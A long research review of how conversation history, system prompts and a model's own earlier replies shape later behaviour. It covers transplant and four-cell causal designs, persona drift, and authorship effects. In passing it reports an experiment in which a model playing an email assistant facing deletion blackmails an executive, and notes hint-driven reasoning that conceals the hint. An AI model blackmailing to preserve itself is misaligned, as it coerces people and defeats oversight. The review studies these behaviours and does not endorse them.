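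They first tested three small models on three sets of questions, using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the 95% interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for every model on every set. The direct effect was generally larger when a line of metadata beside the question gave the answer, but the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the correct option in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. The researchers suggest that a hint which gives the answer away encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while a subtler hint influences the answer through the reasoning.

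In a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had negative indirect effects on both question sets it was tested on. Reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. Yet the same hint had led the model to switch to the hinted answer on 173 of 229 questions in one set. The direct and indirect influences worked against each other, so a proportion mediated would be meaningless here. Zaman and Srivastava did not use the fourth cell, the hinted question with its own reasoning, to calculate their effects. Including it would show how strongly the hint and the reasoning interact.

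### The medical replication

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant experiment with the same model on medical questions. To each question they added either an evidence cue, which was a made-up clinical claim supporting a wrong answer, or an answer cue, which asserted the wrong answer, as in "The correct answer is D." For each kind of cue, they selected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each piece every four sentences and generated 30 continuations per cut, 28,870 in all.

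In the median case, the wrong answer reached a probability of one half 35% of the way through reasoning written with an evidence cue, compared with 72% for an answer cue. This may be because a false finding changes how the model interprets the case from the start, while a bare assertion mainly affects its conclusion. However, Linzmayer and Elhadad had no matching reasoning from questions without a cue, so the late rise with an answer cue could partly reflect a model's usual tendency to settle on an answer near the end.

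They also transplanted reasoning in which the model had resisted the cue. This time they left the cue in the question and measured how quickly the reasoning steered the model away from the wrong answer. Evidence cues and answer cues came in the same order as before. The probability of the wrong answer fell to one half after 29% of the reasoning for evidence cues and 55% for answer cues, though this difference was only just statistically significant (p = .046).

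### From one answer to a long conversation

Cutting, transplanting and resampling work the same way on conversations as on reasoning, but the findings are harder to carry over. Reasoning about a question leads towards an answer, so half of it unsurprisingly points the same way as the whole. Earlier replies in a chat may be unrelated to the latest message, and may influence little more than the style of the next reply. A system prompt can also apply at every turn, whereas a hint bears on a single answer. Finally, as Fresh and Shin point out, two parties generate a conversation jointly, whereas the model alone writes its reasoning, so the four-cell design needs scripted user messages.

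The closest test on long runs crosses histories with models instead of prompts. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used multi-session agent tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. A shopping agent, for example, has to buy items that work with its earlier purchases and fit the remaining budget. One model handled the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the sessions, and another then took over with the full history. They compared the second model's results with its results when it handled every session.

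Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker one's. In the shopping task, the small model Qwen3.5-4B gained about 35 percentage points when it inherited the history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Habits carried over too. With its own history, the larger model mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one, but hardly more often after inheriting the smaller model's history.

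To measure such shifts, Choi and colleagues divide the change caused by the inherited history by the total difference between the two models. This ratio is a proportion mediated, with the choice of model as the treatment. They leave out features on which the two models barely differ, where the ratio would be most unstable.

The second model inherited purchases and plans as well as text, so the effect could come from the text or from what the first model had bought and planned. As a partial control, the researchers compared only pairs of runs with the same successes and failures in every session before the swap. The effects were smaller, but the pattern remained. The correlation between the first model's advantage and the second model's gain was .91, compared with .93 in the full data. Both quantities subtract the second model's own score, which builds in some correlation, but the differences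 between models were as large as 50 points. Runs with matching successes can still differ in their purchases, so the result is best read as the combined effect of the history and the state of the world it left behind.

### Histories the model would not have written

The main weakness of a transplant is that a mixed cell may contain a history the model would never have written under its new prompt. Suppose the prompt requires answers only in French and the transplanted history has 39 replies in English. The cell's score is still valid for a prompt added at turn 40, but it poorly predicts behaviour in conversations that had the prompt from the start, because they contain no such contradiction.

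The contradiction between the instruction and the earlier replies can itself change the model's behaviour. If the model treats the instruction as no longer in force, adherence in the mixed cell falls. If it detects the breach and corrects itself, adherence may be higher than in an ordinary conversation. If it disregards the old replies as someone else's, the history will seem to have little influence.

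Suppose the prompt alone adds .30 to a baseline adherence of .10, the history alone adds .25, and together they add .55. The two mixed cells should then score .40 and .35, and the indirect effect is .25 in both splits. If contradiction lowers adherence by .10 in each mixed cell, the indirect effect becomes .35 in the direct-indirect split and .15 in the indirect-direct split. A large interaction is therefore a reason to suspect that contradiction is affecting adherence, although prompts and histories can also interact for other reasons. Comparing two opposite prompts puts both mixed cells at risk, whereas comparing a prompt with no prompt puts only one at risk, because an absent prompt can't contradict a history.

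Macar and colleagues tested how much it matters whether inserted text fits its surroundings. They call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. In their scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be wiped, and it discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some runs it blackmails the executive. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from either another model's reasoning or the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model generate many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

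Off-policy sentences hardly changed the rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The researchers also recorded how often the model simply carried on with its earlier line of thought, both here and in two other settings:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
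| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Generated at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the first two settings, the model ignored on-policy sentences least often, but in maths it ignored them most often, perhaps because a correction in maths depends less on context. On-policy text therefore doesn't always have an advantage. Any advantage may also come partly from content, since a sentence generated on the spot can refer to the plan the model has just stated, while "But I'm not sure" could go anywhere. Still, a four-cell experiment could easily underestimate the influence of history if its mixed histories fit badly.

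An earlier reply can also contradict a model's own preferences. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) selected either-or questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings, such as a choice between indie and blockbuster games. They then inserted an earlier reply that chose the other option and asked for a final answer. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice but, when asked, accepted the inserted reply as its own. In only 4%, it said the reply was not its own but still chose the same option as the reply.

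A model may return to its usual choice because the inserted reply had little influence, rather than in reaction to the contradiction. But the result shows that a model can depart from a history without any sign of recognising that it didn't write the text. In further tests, differences in style mainly affected whether models said a reply wasn't theirs, while disagreement with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

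### Checking whether a transplant fits

One check is to measure how likely each history is under each prompt. For a history m whose replies contain T tokens, the average log-probability per token under prompt x is

ℓ_x(m) = (1/T) Σ_t log p(m_t | x, all earlier text).

The researcher calculates this for a transplanted history under its new prompt and compares it with the values for histories the model wrote under that prompt. If the transplanted histories fall well outside that range, the mixed cell is off-policy. The calculation is straightforward for open-weight models, but a commercial interface may provide probabilities only for newly generated text.

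The probability of the whole history is no use for this because practically every long transplant would fail. In the earlier example of a 40-turn conversation, the model had written 9,750 tokens before its last reply. A difference of only 0.05 per token in natural log probability would make the whole history about 10^212 times less likely under one prompt than under the other. The average can be too lenient, because it can hide one impossible sentence among hundreds of ordinary ones, so it makes sense to check the least likely reply as well.

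Passing this check is not enough, because Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct sentences with access to the model's log-probabilities, and these still had less effect than sentences the model had generated itself. A researcher should therefore also count, in each cell, how often the model apologises for its earlier replies or comments on them, and continue some conversations for several turns to see whether the first reply after a transplant is unusual. Prompts that differ less, such as word limits of 50 and 80, will produce histories that fit both prompts better.

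Software can also introduce a mismatch. Wang and colleagues found that their testing program had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded a transcript. Removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text. Researchers should therefore run all four cells through the same software, including the two in which the prompt stays the same, and inspect the raw requests.

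If the mixed histories still fit badly, a researcher can build more natural ones turn by turn. To measure the effect of long replies under a brevity prompt, they can generate several replies at each turn with that prompt in place and keep a long one. If one reply in ten is long, building a history of 39 long replies takes about 390 attempts, whereas getting one by chance would take about 10^39 full conversations. This method measures a history effect at a fixed prompt rather than an indirect effect, but the model wrote every reply under that prompt.

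### How many histories to generate

Suppose each cell has 400 independent continuations, and about half of them follow the prompt. The standard error of the difference between two cells is

√(.5 × .5/400 + .5 × .5/400) = .035,

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far on each side, or about ±.07. This is enough to detect the indirect effect of .25 in the first worked example, but not the .05 in the second. Narrowing the interval to ±.02 would take about 4,800 continuations per cell. The interaction involves all four cells, so with 400 in each its interval is wider, at about ±.10.

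These figures assume that every continuation comes from a different history. In the first worked example, adherence with the prompt was .90 after a history of mostly short replies and .40 after one of mostly long replies, and the average for histories written with the prompt was .70. A researcher who generated 400 continuations of one history would get a figure close to .90 or .40 instead of .70, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

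The loss of precision depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between histories. With r continuations per history, the variance of the cell's average is

1 + (r − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all the continuations were independent. In the cell just described, ρ is about .29. If it is .3 and the researcher generates 20 continuations of each of 20 histories, the factor is 6.7. The 400 continuations are then worth only 60 independent ones, and the interval for a difference between two such cells grows to ±.18. Even unlimited continuations of those 20 histories would leave it at ±.17.

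Generating several continuations per history can be more efficient than generating one, because a history up to turn 40 takes 39 replies and each continuation takes only one. With ρ at .3, about seven continuations per history under each prompt is the most efficient. For example, 160 histories with seven continuations under each prompt give the same precision as 400 histories with one, but need about half as many generated replies (8,480 instead of 16,400 for each set of histories).

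Macar and colleagues used both approaches. In the hint experiment, 100 continuations per cut gave a fairly precise curve for each piece of reasoning, but the general pattern is based on 40 pieces. In a separate experiment on job applications, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé and continued each piece once from every sentence, which is better suited to estimating an average effect.

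Clustering usually adds less uncertainty to estimates of direct effects than to estimates of indirect effects. Each direct effect compares the two prompts after the same histories, so differences between histories largely cancel if switching prompts changes adherence by a similar amount after each history. An indirect effect compares two separate sets of histories, so those differences don't cancel.

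To get an interval that allows for clustering, a researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole histories. From each prompt's set of histories, they draw at random with replacement until they have as many as before. They keep all the continuations of each drawn history, under both prompts and at every cut point. They then recalculate the effects, repeat the process several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling individual continuations would treat 20 continuations of one history as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

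Averaging within each history first prevents histories with more usable continuations from counting more. Choi and colleagues give each sequence of tasks equal weight, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* gives each conversation equal weight in its breakdown of Turn Surgery outcomes. Linzmayer and Elhadad computed their intervals by resampling whole pieces of reasoning, which is the right unit, but the intervals can be too narrow with only 20 pieces per cue. If many histories share a scripted user conversation, the researcher should resample the scripts instead, because 400 histories from five scripts still cover the model's behaviour with only five users.

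## Testing whether it matters that the words are the model's own

Crossing prompts with histories shows how much of a prompt's effect passes through the model's earlier replies, but not why those replies affect it. The model may be responding to what they say, to their place in the assistant's turns, or to something distinctive about its own writing. Leaving the replies out changes all three at once. Şenol (2026) reports in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* that GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of 48 maths problems when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own earlier replies. Şenol doesn't attribute the gap to content alone, because length and message positions also differed.

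### Content, role and authorship

Each property needs its own contrast:

| Property | What the researcher changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the reply says | Its role, length and writer |
| Role | Whether the text appears as the assistant's, the user's or a tool's | The exact wording |
| Authorship | Which model wrote the reply | Its role and, as far as possible, its content |

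The length-matched placeholder in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* nearly isolates the effect of content, but it also replaced the model's writing with the researchers'. Sinha and colleagues' adding task isolates this effect better, because both the right and the wrong answers in the history were artificial.

Authorship is the hardest factor to isolate. A model reads only tokens, so if there is no hidden reasoning, it responds the same way to two identical transcripts whoever wrote them. Authorship can matter only if the model's own writing differs from other text in a way that affects it, or if the transcript indicates who the writer was. A test of real authorship therefore has to change the wording, and any effect may then arise because one writer's replies are better than the other's.

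The way round this is to have two models, A and B, each read both histories. Let S(w, r) be the score of reader r after a history by writer w. The own-text effect is

OWN = ½[S(A,A) + S(B,B) − S(A,B) − S(B,A)].

In an invented example, model A repeats a bad habit in 60% of runs after its own history and 45% after B's. Model B repeats it in 50% of runs after its own history and 55% after A's. The own-text effect appears to be 15 points from A's results alone and −5 points from B's alone. The formula gives 5 points, because it cancels out any general tendency of A's histories to be more influential.

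There are two main explanations for why a model's earlier replies influence its later ones. On the ownership account, a model gives special weight to text that it treats as its own. On the imitation account, any text in the assistant's turns serves as an example of how the assistant behaves. Suppose another model wrote the history and nothing in it reveals this. The imitation account predicts that the new model will take up the other's habits about as readily as it continues its own. The ownership account predicts a weaker influence, provided that the model responds differently to text it didn't write. If the assistant label alone makes a model treat text as its own, both accounts predict the same result.

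### Moving a false claim between roles

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model corrects the same false claim more readily when it appears under a different role. They inserted a false claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a maths problem, into the model's reasoning as one of its own thoughts. For each test, they kept 30 problems on which the model continued for two turns without correcting the claim, and then asked it to audit its reasoning.

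In the other conditions, they left the original claim in place and added an exact copy just before that request. The copy appeared as a user message, a calculator's output, or an entry labelled "memory" in a system message. A separate model judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. These are some of the correction rates:

| Model and task | Own thought only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
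|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one outside role raised the rate significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, or 9 after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gaps are probably larger than on ordinary problems, because the researchers selected problems on which the model had already let the claim pass when it appeared as the model's own thought.

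The added copy makes the claim more prominent and more recent, which could explain the result even if role had no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Qwen a second copy in the same late position, still presented as its own thought. The correction rate rose only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was a memory entry. Repetition and recency therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

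Further tests on Qwen make it less clear that role explains the rest. Putting the copy in plain brackets, with no role label, raised the rate to 33%, and a meaningless pair of tags raised it to 40%, nearly as high as the user and tool roles. A system message with the nonsense label "xqzy" in place of "memory" reached only 30%, so the 70% rate with "memory" seems to depend on that word as well as on the role. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can usually check a claim in their own reasoning but don't treat it as something separate that they can reject.

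Correcting a claim aloud also differs from resisting its influence. When the false claim appeared only as the model's own thought, Qwen still reached the right final answer on 77% of the maths problems and Llama on 70%. None of the outside roles changed these figures significantly, though with 30 problems the study could have missed a moderate change.

Another test inserted a false claim into problems that Qwen had solved correctly. Qwen adopted the claim in its final answer 83% of the time when it appeared as Qwen's own thought, and at most 3% of the time when it came from outside. That would be a very large effect of role on behaviour, but it is hard to reconcile with the 77% of right answers in the main test, which used different problems and prompts. The adoption rate for outside claims also depended on the instructions, rising from 3% to 70% when the prompt told Qwen to treat the memory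 entry as true without checking it.

The researchers wrote or chose all these claims, so the experiment tests the effect of the role a claim is assigned, not of who wrote it. If the 83% figure holds up, text presented as a model's own thought can strongly influence the model even when the model didn't generate it.

### Errors from the user and errors in the assistant's turns

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of putting a wrong answer into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the user suggested it ("I think the correct answer is…"), or it appeared as the assistant's earlier reply and the user then asked the same question again without comment.

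On problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 39% after a user's error and 37% after the assistant's. In coding, it fell by 45% after one wrong suggestion from the user and by 36% after five wrong replies from the assistant. Neither result suggests that errors in the assistant's turns lower accuracy more than errors in the user's.

The result was the opposite for opinions. Nam and colleagues asked the models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, then showed them the view they usually rejected. The models switched to that view in 28% of answers when it appeared as their own earlier reply and in 18% when it appeared as the user's view. When shown neither, they departed from their usual view less than 5% of the time. Agreement with the user therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the models switched more often when the view was supposedly their own.

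An open-ended test used text that the model had itself written. The researchers took one of a model's 50 answers to a question, showed it to the model as either the user's text or the assistant's, and sampled 50 new answers. On one set of real users' questions, Gemini originally averaged 49 different answers out of 50. This fell to 28 after one copy from the user, 34 after two copies in the assistant's turns, and 8 after five assistant copies. Claude averaged 42 both with and without the user's copy, but 18 after five assistant copies. The effect of role thus varied between models, and repetition mattered a good deal.

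The most useful test of whether authorship matters used errors drawn at random. Seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered difficult four-option science questions after seeing a randomly chosen wrong option as the assistant's earlier answer. When a model then answered wrongly, it chose the inserted option 45–87% of the time after two such replies and 75–99% after ten. A model that ignored the history would choose that option in about a third of its wrong answers, since there are three wrong options.

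Text can therefore strongly influence a model even when the model was unlikely to write it. Nam and colleagues suspect that a model's own errors would influence it even more, but they did not compare the two kinds of error on the same questions. The user's suggestion also had an effect in most of these models, with match rates of 35–89% after one error, so the text doesn't have to appear in the assistant's role either.

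### Inheriting another model's history

If models imitate whatever is in the assistant's turns, they should also pick up habits from a different model's turns. Choi and colleagues found that this happened when one model took over another's tasks. To see which part of the history caused it, they gave the second model the history in one of three forms: raw, with the reasoning removed but the actions and results kept, or with each earlier session reduced to a summary.

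The researchers measured habits such as the number of words in a search query, then calculated the share of habits on which the new model was closer to its predecessor's usual behaviour than to its own. For the two Qwen3.5 models, this share was highest with the raw history. Removing the reasoning lowered it in all three environments and in both directions, and using summaries usually lowered it further.

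Some of that fall may come from the editing itself. Choi and colleagues measured each model's usual behaviour with its own raw history, so a model reading an edited history could move away from both reference points. Qwen3.5-27B also wrote all the summaries, so when it took over from the smaller model, it read its own words instead of its predecessor's. But the smaller model also showed less transfer when it read summaries written by its predecessor, so the change of writer can't be the only reason.

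Less imitation did not always mean better work. The table gives the average percentage of remaining tasks that the new model completed:

| Change of model | Raw history | Reasoning removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

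Summaries helped a strong model that took over from a weak one, while a weak model did much better with its predecessor's full history. The reasoning also contained intermediate results and checks, so removing it took away information as well as examples of how to work.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through a coding task. They kept every change to the files, but either passed on the full history or removed it. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 69% of tasks when it inherited the history of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and 72% when it inherited only Haiku's changes to the files. Haiku solved 66% with Opus's history and 61% without it. Two GPT-5.6 models showed the same pattern with larger gaps, so the history has an effect apart from the work already done.

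The comparison has a flaw, because it changed two things at once. A model given the full history was not told that it had taken over from another model, whereas a model given no history was told that a previous agent had worked on the task.

Ganz and colleagues also had either the outgoing or the incoming model write the handover summary. If models worked better from their own words, the incoming model's summary should have had an advantage, but it did in only one of four comparisons, by 0.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence about conversation history because the summaries could differ in quality and appeared in a handover message, not as the assistant's earlier replies.

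### Comparing a model's own text with other text

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had each of nine models write the final reply in conversations begun by itself and by each of the other eight. A test of authorship needs every such pairing. One set of conversations consisted of questions about a passage, and in the other, each turn added formatting instructions.

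DeepSeek-V3.2 answered the passage questions less accurately after every other model's history than after its own, while the reverse was true for Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the 72 comparisons between foreign and own histories, foreign histories gave an average gain of .004 on the passage questions (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 2 percentage points on the formatting task. Every model appears equally often as writer and reader, so differences in general ability cancel out, as in the formula for OWN.

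Having its own earlier replies in the history therefore gave a model no overall performance advantage. This doesn't rule out a stronger influence on its behaviour, because a model could copy its own mistakes more closely and score worse as a result.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a clearer difference by looking at the model's probabilities. They measured entropy,

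H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v,

where p_v is the probability of token v coming next. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers by itself and four other models to the same 20 prompts, formatted as assistant text, as user text, or with no role. Its entropy was lowest for its own answers in all three formats, and the assistant format lowered it further.

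When five models read one another's answers, each had the lowest entropy on its own answers, so the effect probably isn't just due to Llama's answers being easier to predict. The version of Llama without chat training did not have lower entropy on the chat model's answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, so Nam and colleagues' results with small models may understate how much authorship matters in large ones.

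The important factor seems to be whether the text fits what the model would have written at that point. Llama's entropy rose when the researchers asked it to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is", even though Llama had written those words itself in reply to a request about haggis. Similarly, entropy was lowest when Llama read its text under the same persona prompt it had when writing it. A conversation history moved to a different system prompt is therefore partly foreign to the model, even when the same model wrote all of it.

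Low entropy should make a model less likely to break an established pattern by chance. But G. and Lindsey measured token probabilities, not drift, and nobody has shown that the difference changes how closely a model follows its system prompt late in a conversation.

### Ownership or imitation?

The best evidence that ownership matters comes from telling a model who wrote an answer. Models tend to stick to their first answer when they can see it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that this bias disappeared or became much smaller when the model was told that another language model of similar size had given the answer. The model's belief about who wrote the answer evidently matters, but imitation could still explain part of the result, because an answer attributed to another model is no longer an example of what this assistant does.

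In ordinary transcripts, models rarely show signs of noticing a change of writer. Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations and tested 14 models. Several could identify the replaced turns better than chance when asked, but when just told to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on them. A model's failure to mention a replaced turn doesn't prove that it treats the text as its own, since G. and Lindsey found that explicit detection and the entropy effect depend on different mechanisms inside Llama.

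Imitation explains more of the behavioural results than ownership does. It accounts for the habits that agents pick up from other models, the repetition of random errors, and the goal drift that strong agents inherit from weaker ones. None of these effects requires the model to have written the text. The ownership account can explain them only if the assistant label is enough to make a model treat text as its own, and in that case it would not matter whether the model actually wrote the text.

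A model's earlier replies could still influence it more because it actually wrote them. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, on-policy sentences changed the model's behaviour more than sentences it hadn't written, though fit and content could explain that without any sense of ownership. To test this, a researcher could have two models rewrite each other's drifted replies without changing the content, then have both models continue from both versions, with and without a note saying who wrote them. The difference between continuing from its own text and from the other model's would measure the effect of real authorship, and the difference made by the note would measure the effect of believed authorship.

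## Persona drift

Most studies of persona drift measure how much a persona fades over a conversation, but few can show whether the prompt, the model's own replies or the user's messages cause the fading.

### Two chatbots and the attention account

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant. Each had its own system prompt from a set of 100, such as "Always reply in French". After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each one, replaced the simulated user's message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the assistant answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating how likely it was to be French.

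The assistant's average score over 200 pairs of prompts fell as the conversation went on. The assistant also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could not see and must have picked up from the messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its persona better, but its score still dropped by 10%.

The researchers suspected a mechanism called attention. When a language model processes a token, it draws on the earlier tokens in different proportions, known as attention weights. If α_{t,i} is the weight that token *t* gives to token *i*, and the system prompt has P tokens, the prompt's share of attention is

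π(t) = α_{t,1} + α_{t,2} + … + α_{t,P}.

In one part of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, this share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply between replies. Li and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using a simplified network, in which the tokens the model generates stay close to the prompt's tokens in the network's internal space, while the user's tokens can lie anywhere and spread the conversation over a wider region. On this account, the user's messages weaken the prompt's influence, and the model's own replies barely affect it.

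The researchers acknowledge that their evidence shows only that attention and persona decline together, so it can't distinguish this explanation from others. By round eight the model has read more user text and more of its own replies, some of which have already strayed from the prompt, and any of these could lower the score. Drift persisted when the simulated user had no persona, so the user's persona can't be the whole cause, but in that test the model still read ordinary user text and its own replies.

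Li and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the prompt, which helped it keep its persona. This doesn't show that declining attention caused the drift, because extra attention might help whatever the cause of the drift. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared a boost that grew with the length of the conversation, meant to cancel the decline, with a constant boost of the same average size. The growing boost did no better than the constant one.

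Another problem with the two-chatbot design is that eight rounds between two copies of LLaMA2 may partly measure the behaviour LLaMA2 settles into when it talks to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes 20-turn debates in which copies of the same model settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each shifted towards the other's style, though some models shifted much more than others.

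### Following the prompt's trace through fixed text

A test of whether the prompt's direct effect fades should hold the later text fixed. Xiang placed the same human-written passage after two different prompts and measured the distance between the model's internal states as it processed the passage. The distance shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models α was about .55 to .7, so each doubling of t reduced the distance by about a third.

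This is better evidence for a fading direct effect than attention weights are. Xiang calls those weights a misleading proxy because some tokens attract a lot of attention without carrying information about the prompt. When the models wrote their own text, the prompt's language remained detectable in it. This fits the idea that a model's earlier replies can preserve an instruction as its direct effect fades.

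The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts were ordinary passages rather than instructions. A small internal trace might also be enough to keep a model answering in French. It also matters whether the trace disappears or levels off. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) scored the same poems under different prompts and modelled the gap in token probabilities as y = ae^(−bx) + c, where x is the position in the poem and c is the gap that remains. Xiang's power law instead decays towards zero. The two curves can look alike over a hundred tokens but imply different answers about whether a system prompt has any direct influence after ten thousand.

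### A persona over a hundred rounds

Scripted users avoid the problem of two chatbots influencing each other. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from four families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Each model played eight fictional characters, among them the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and answered the same questions without a persona as a baseline. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

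The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation, and added the same test questions after each cut to compare answers across histories of different lengths. The longest conversation for each model filled less than three quarters of its context window, so text falling outside that window can't explain the results.

Fidelity to the character fell, and the answers became more like the baseline's. In a personality questionnaire, the models' traits moved away from the character's and towards their own traits without a persona. Some changes were improvements. Models with a persona were at first more willing to answer harmful requests, but their refusal rate rose towards the baseline as the conversation continued. Larger models also lost some of the persona, but less than smaller ones.

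An analysis of the wording gave a similar result. The researchers used software to find words and word combinations that distinguished answers with a persona from answers without one, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful Gaston. It found 41% fewer of these after the full conversation than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

These results cover only the two matched cells of the four-cell design: each persona prompt with the history written under it, Y(1,M(1)), and the baseline with its own history, Y(0,M(0)). The difference between them is the prompt's total effect, which shrank. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing text dilutes the persona description, which would weaken the direct effect. But the same decline could occur if the model gave a few replies that were less in character and then imitated them.

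Two more runs at each cut point would complete the design:

1. Put the persona prompt before the baseline's history and ask the test questions. This gives Y(1,M(0)).
2. Remove the persona prompt, keep the history written under it, and ask the same questions. This gives Y(0,M(1)).

Both histories should contain the same user questions in the same order. At the first cut there is no history, so the crossed runs should match the original runs, which helps check the software.

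The invented scores below show why these runs matter. Suppose that fidelity on a five-point scale starts at 4.5 with the persona and 1.5 without it, and that after 100 rounds the scores are 3.0 and 1.5. The total effect has halved, from 3.0 to 1.5, in both of these cases:

| After 100 rounds | The history carries the persona | The prompt carries the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, persona history | 3.0 | 3.0 |
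| Persona prompt, baseline history | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| No persona prompt, persona history | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No persona prompt, baseline history | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct effect | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Indirect effect | 1.2 | 0.1 |

If the conversation history maintains the persona, removing the prompt after 100 rounds, or adding it to a conversation that had run without it, would have little effect. If the prompt maintains the persona, both changes would have a large effect. In either case, clearing the conversation would restore the starting score of 4.5, because the model would then read only the prompt. The matched cells alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

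The crossed runs would need more histories than the original study generated. It had only two baseline histories for each model and type of conversation, one for each order of the questions. New scripts would be more useful than repeated runs, because the researchers set the temperature to zero and repeating a script would produce nearly the same history.

Testing all four cells would still not measure the effect of ordinary assistant replies that the model writes with or without a persona, so the researcher would also need a neutral history.

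### Why talking about the persona helps

The persona lasted longer in interviews than in conversations made up of ordinary requests, and differences in token count did not explain this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think task instructions pull the model away from its character. A request for a recipe calls for something close to a standard assistant answer, while a question like "Can you tell me a little about yourself?" calls for an answer in character.

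The model's own replies may add to the difference. An interview fills the history with in-character answers that the model can imitate, while requests for recipes and travel plans fill it with ordinary assistant replies. The interview questions may also act as reminders of the persona, even if the answers have no effect. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the interview questions and replacing the answers with neutral text. If the persona still lasted, the questions would be enough to sustain it.

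Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The researchers rated the replies within each conversation for style and knowledge of the character, and a shortbread recipe offers less opportunity to show either. The questionnaire is a fairer comparison because its questions were the same after both kinds of conversation, and those answers also moved further towards the baseline after ordinary requests. However, answers about the character's background and expertise got worse after both kinds of conversation, with no significant difference between them. Talking about the persona seems to preserve some aspects of it better than others.

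### An early shift in coding sessions

The hundred-round conversations suggest gradual decline, but *ContextEcho* found a different pattern in recorded coding sessions. The researchers copied a session at several points, asked each copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the answer. This method, known as forking, prevents one test question from affecting the next. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

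A judge model scored each answer from 0 (lost the usual assistant manner) to 3 (fully kept it). The drift score was the average after filler minus the average after the real session. A typical drifted answer named Python as a favourite, where the model would normally have said it had no preferences. This is drift from a model's default manner rather than from a particular system prompt.

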